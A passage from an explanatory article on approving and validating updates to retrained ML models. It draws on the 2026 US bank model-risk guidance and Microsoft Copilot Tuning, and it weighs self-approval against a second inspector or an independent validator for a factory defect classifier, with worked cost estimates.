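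For most factories, responsibility for a bad update will depend more on the supply contract and product liability law than on the AI Act. The legal analyst's contract summaries probably aren't a high-risk use either. Microsoft makes its customers responsible for checking that a tuned agent's output is accurate and appropriate, so her firm would have difficulty blaming Microsoft if a summary left out a termination date.

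### Independent checks at American banks

Banks have long asked someone other than a model's developer to examine it. From 2011, American banks followed joint guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

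The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) retains the idea of "effective challenge", a critical examination by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a colleague who finds a fault and can't delay the release offers little protection.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. The Federal Reserve accepts exceptions for urgent needs, with limits on the model's use or closer monitoring until validation is complete. Suppose a fraud analyst wants to retrain a classifier on Friday because a new scam is spreading. The bank could release the update only for the affected type of payment, have people review a sample of its decisions and complete the validation the following week.

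The guidance does not require a full validation after every retraining. How often a bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for a bank to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments it makes to a vendor's model. A bank that lets analysts retrain a purchased model can't leave that work to the vendor.

Regulators' guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that they would criticize a bank if its weak risk management led to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

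The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it covers the fraud classifier but not a language model that an analyst has tuned to summarise loan contracts. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls for such systems, and KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about them.

### Who should approve an update

The inspector who relabelled the tool marks also approved version 15. Letting people approve their own updates is quick, and they know better than anyone what they were trying to fix. But they are likely to overlook the same things when approving an update as when making it. Inspectors also benefit from a shorter recheck queue.

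Microsoft's Copilot Tuning lets an organisation's administrator decide who may tune an agent. This restriction keeps untrained staff from tuning agents, but it does not provide a second opinion on a finished update, which some of the healthcare workers in the EXMOS interviews wanted.

The time that each arrangement takes in the factory can at least be estimated, assuming a minute to inspect each part:

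| Approver | Staff time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector who made the update | A few minutes to read the results | Repeats their own mistakes |
| A second inspector | Just under two hours to inspect the 108 parts on which the versions disagree in a day | May share the first inspector's standard and backlog |
| An independent validator | The same two hours, plus about 180 hours to build a separate test set with 217 defects | Knows the parts less well, and the factory has to wait |

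A second inspector who examined the 108 parts without knowing how either version had scored them would probably have found most of the eight cracks. If one update in 20 is as bad as version 15 and would otherwise run for 15 days, a review that catches every bad update prevents an average of six missed defects per update. The review takes 108 minutes, so it is worth doing if a missed defect costs more than paying the inspector for 18 minutes. If the second inspector catches only half of the bad updates, the threshold rises to 36 minutes' pay. A part that leaks in a customer's machine will usually cost more than that.

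The 180 hours for an independent test set are harder to justify for a single update, but the factory can reuse the set for several updates if it limits how much people learn from each result. An independent validator is most useful when the inspector's standard may have shifted, because a close colleague's standard may have shifted too.

Delaying an update can also do harm. If an update would safely remove 100 false alarms a day, a delay of ten working days adds about 17 hours of rechecking. If an update would catch ten more defective parts a day, the same delay lets 100 of them leave the factory. Relying on an independent validator who is available only once a month could therefore do more harm than relying on a second inspector who is available the same afternoon.

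A sensible factory would match the review to the type of change. A second inspector could approve a routine batch of new photographs after checking the disagreements. An independent validator could examine any change to the classes, the threshold or the definition of a defect, and periodically review the accumulated updates. The software would have to enforce this by keeping the release button locked until the right person had approved the update. Otherwise, an inspector who has a long queue and sees that the updated model scores better will be tempted to release it without approval.
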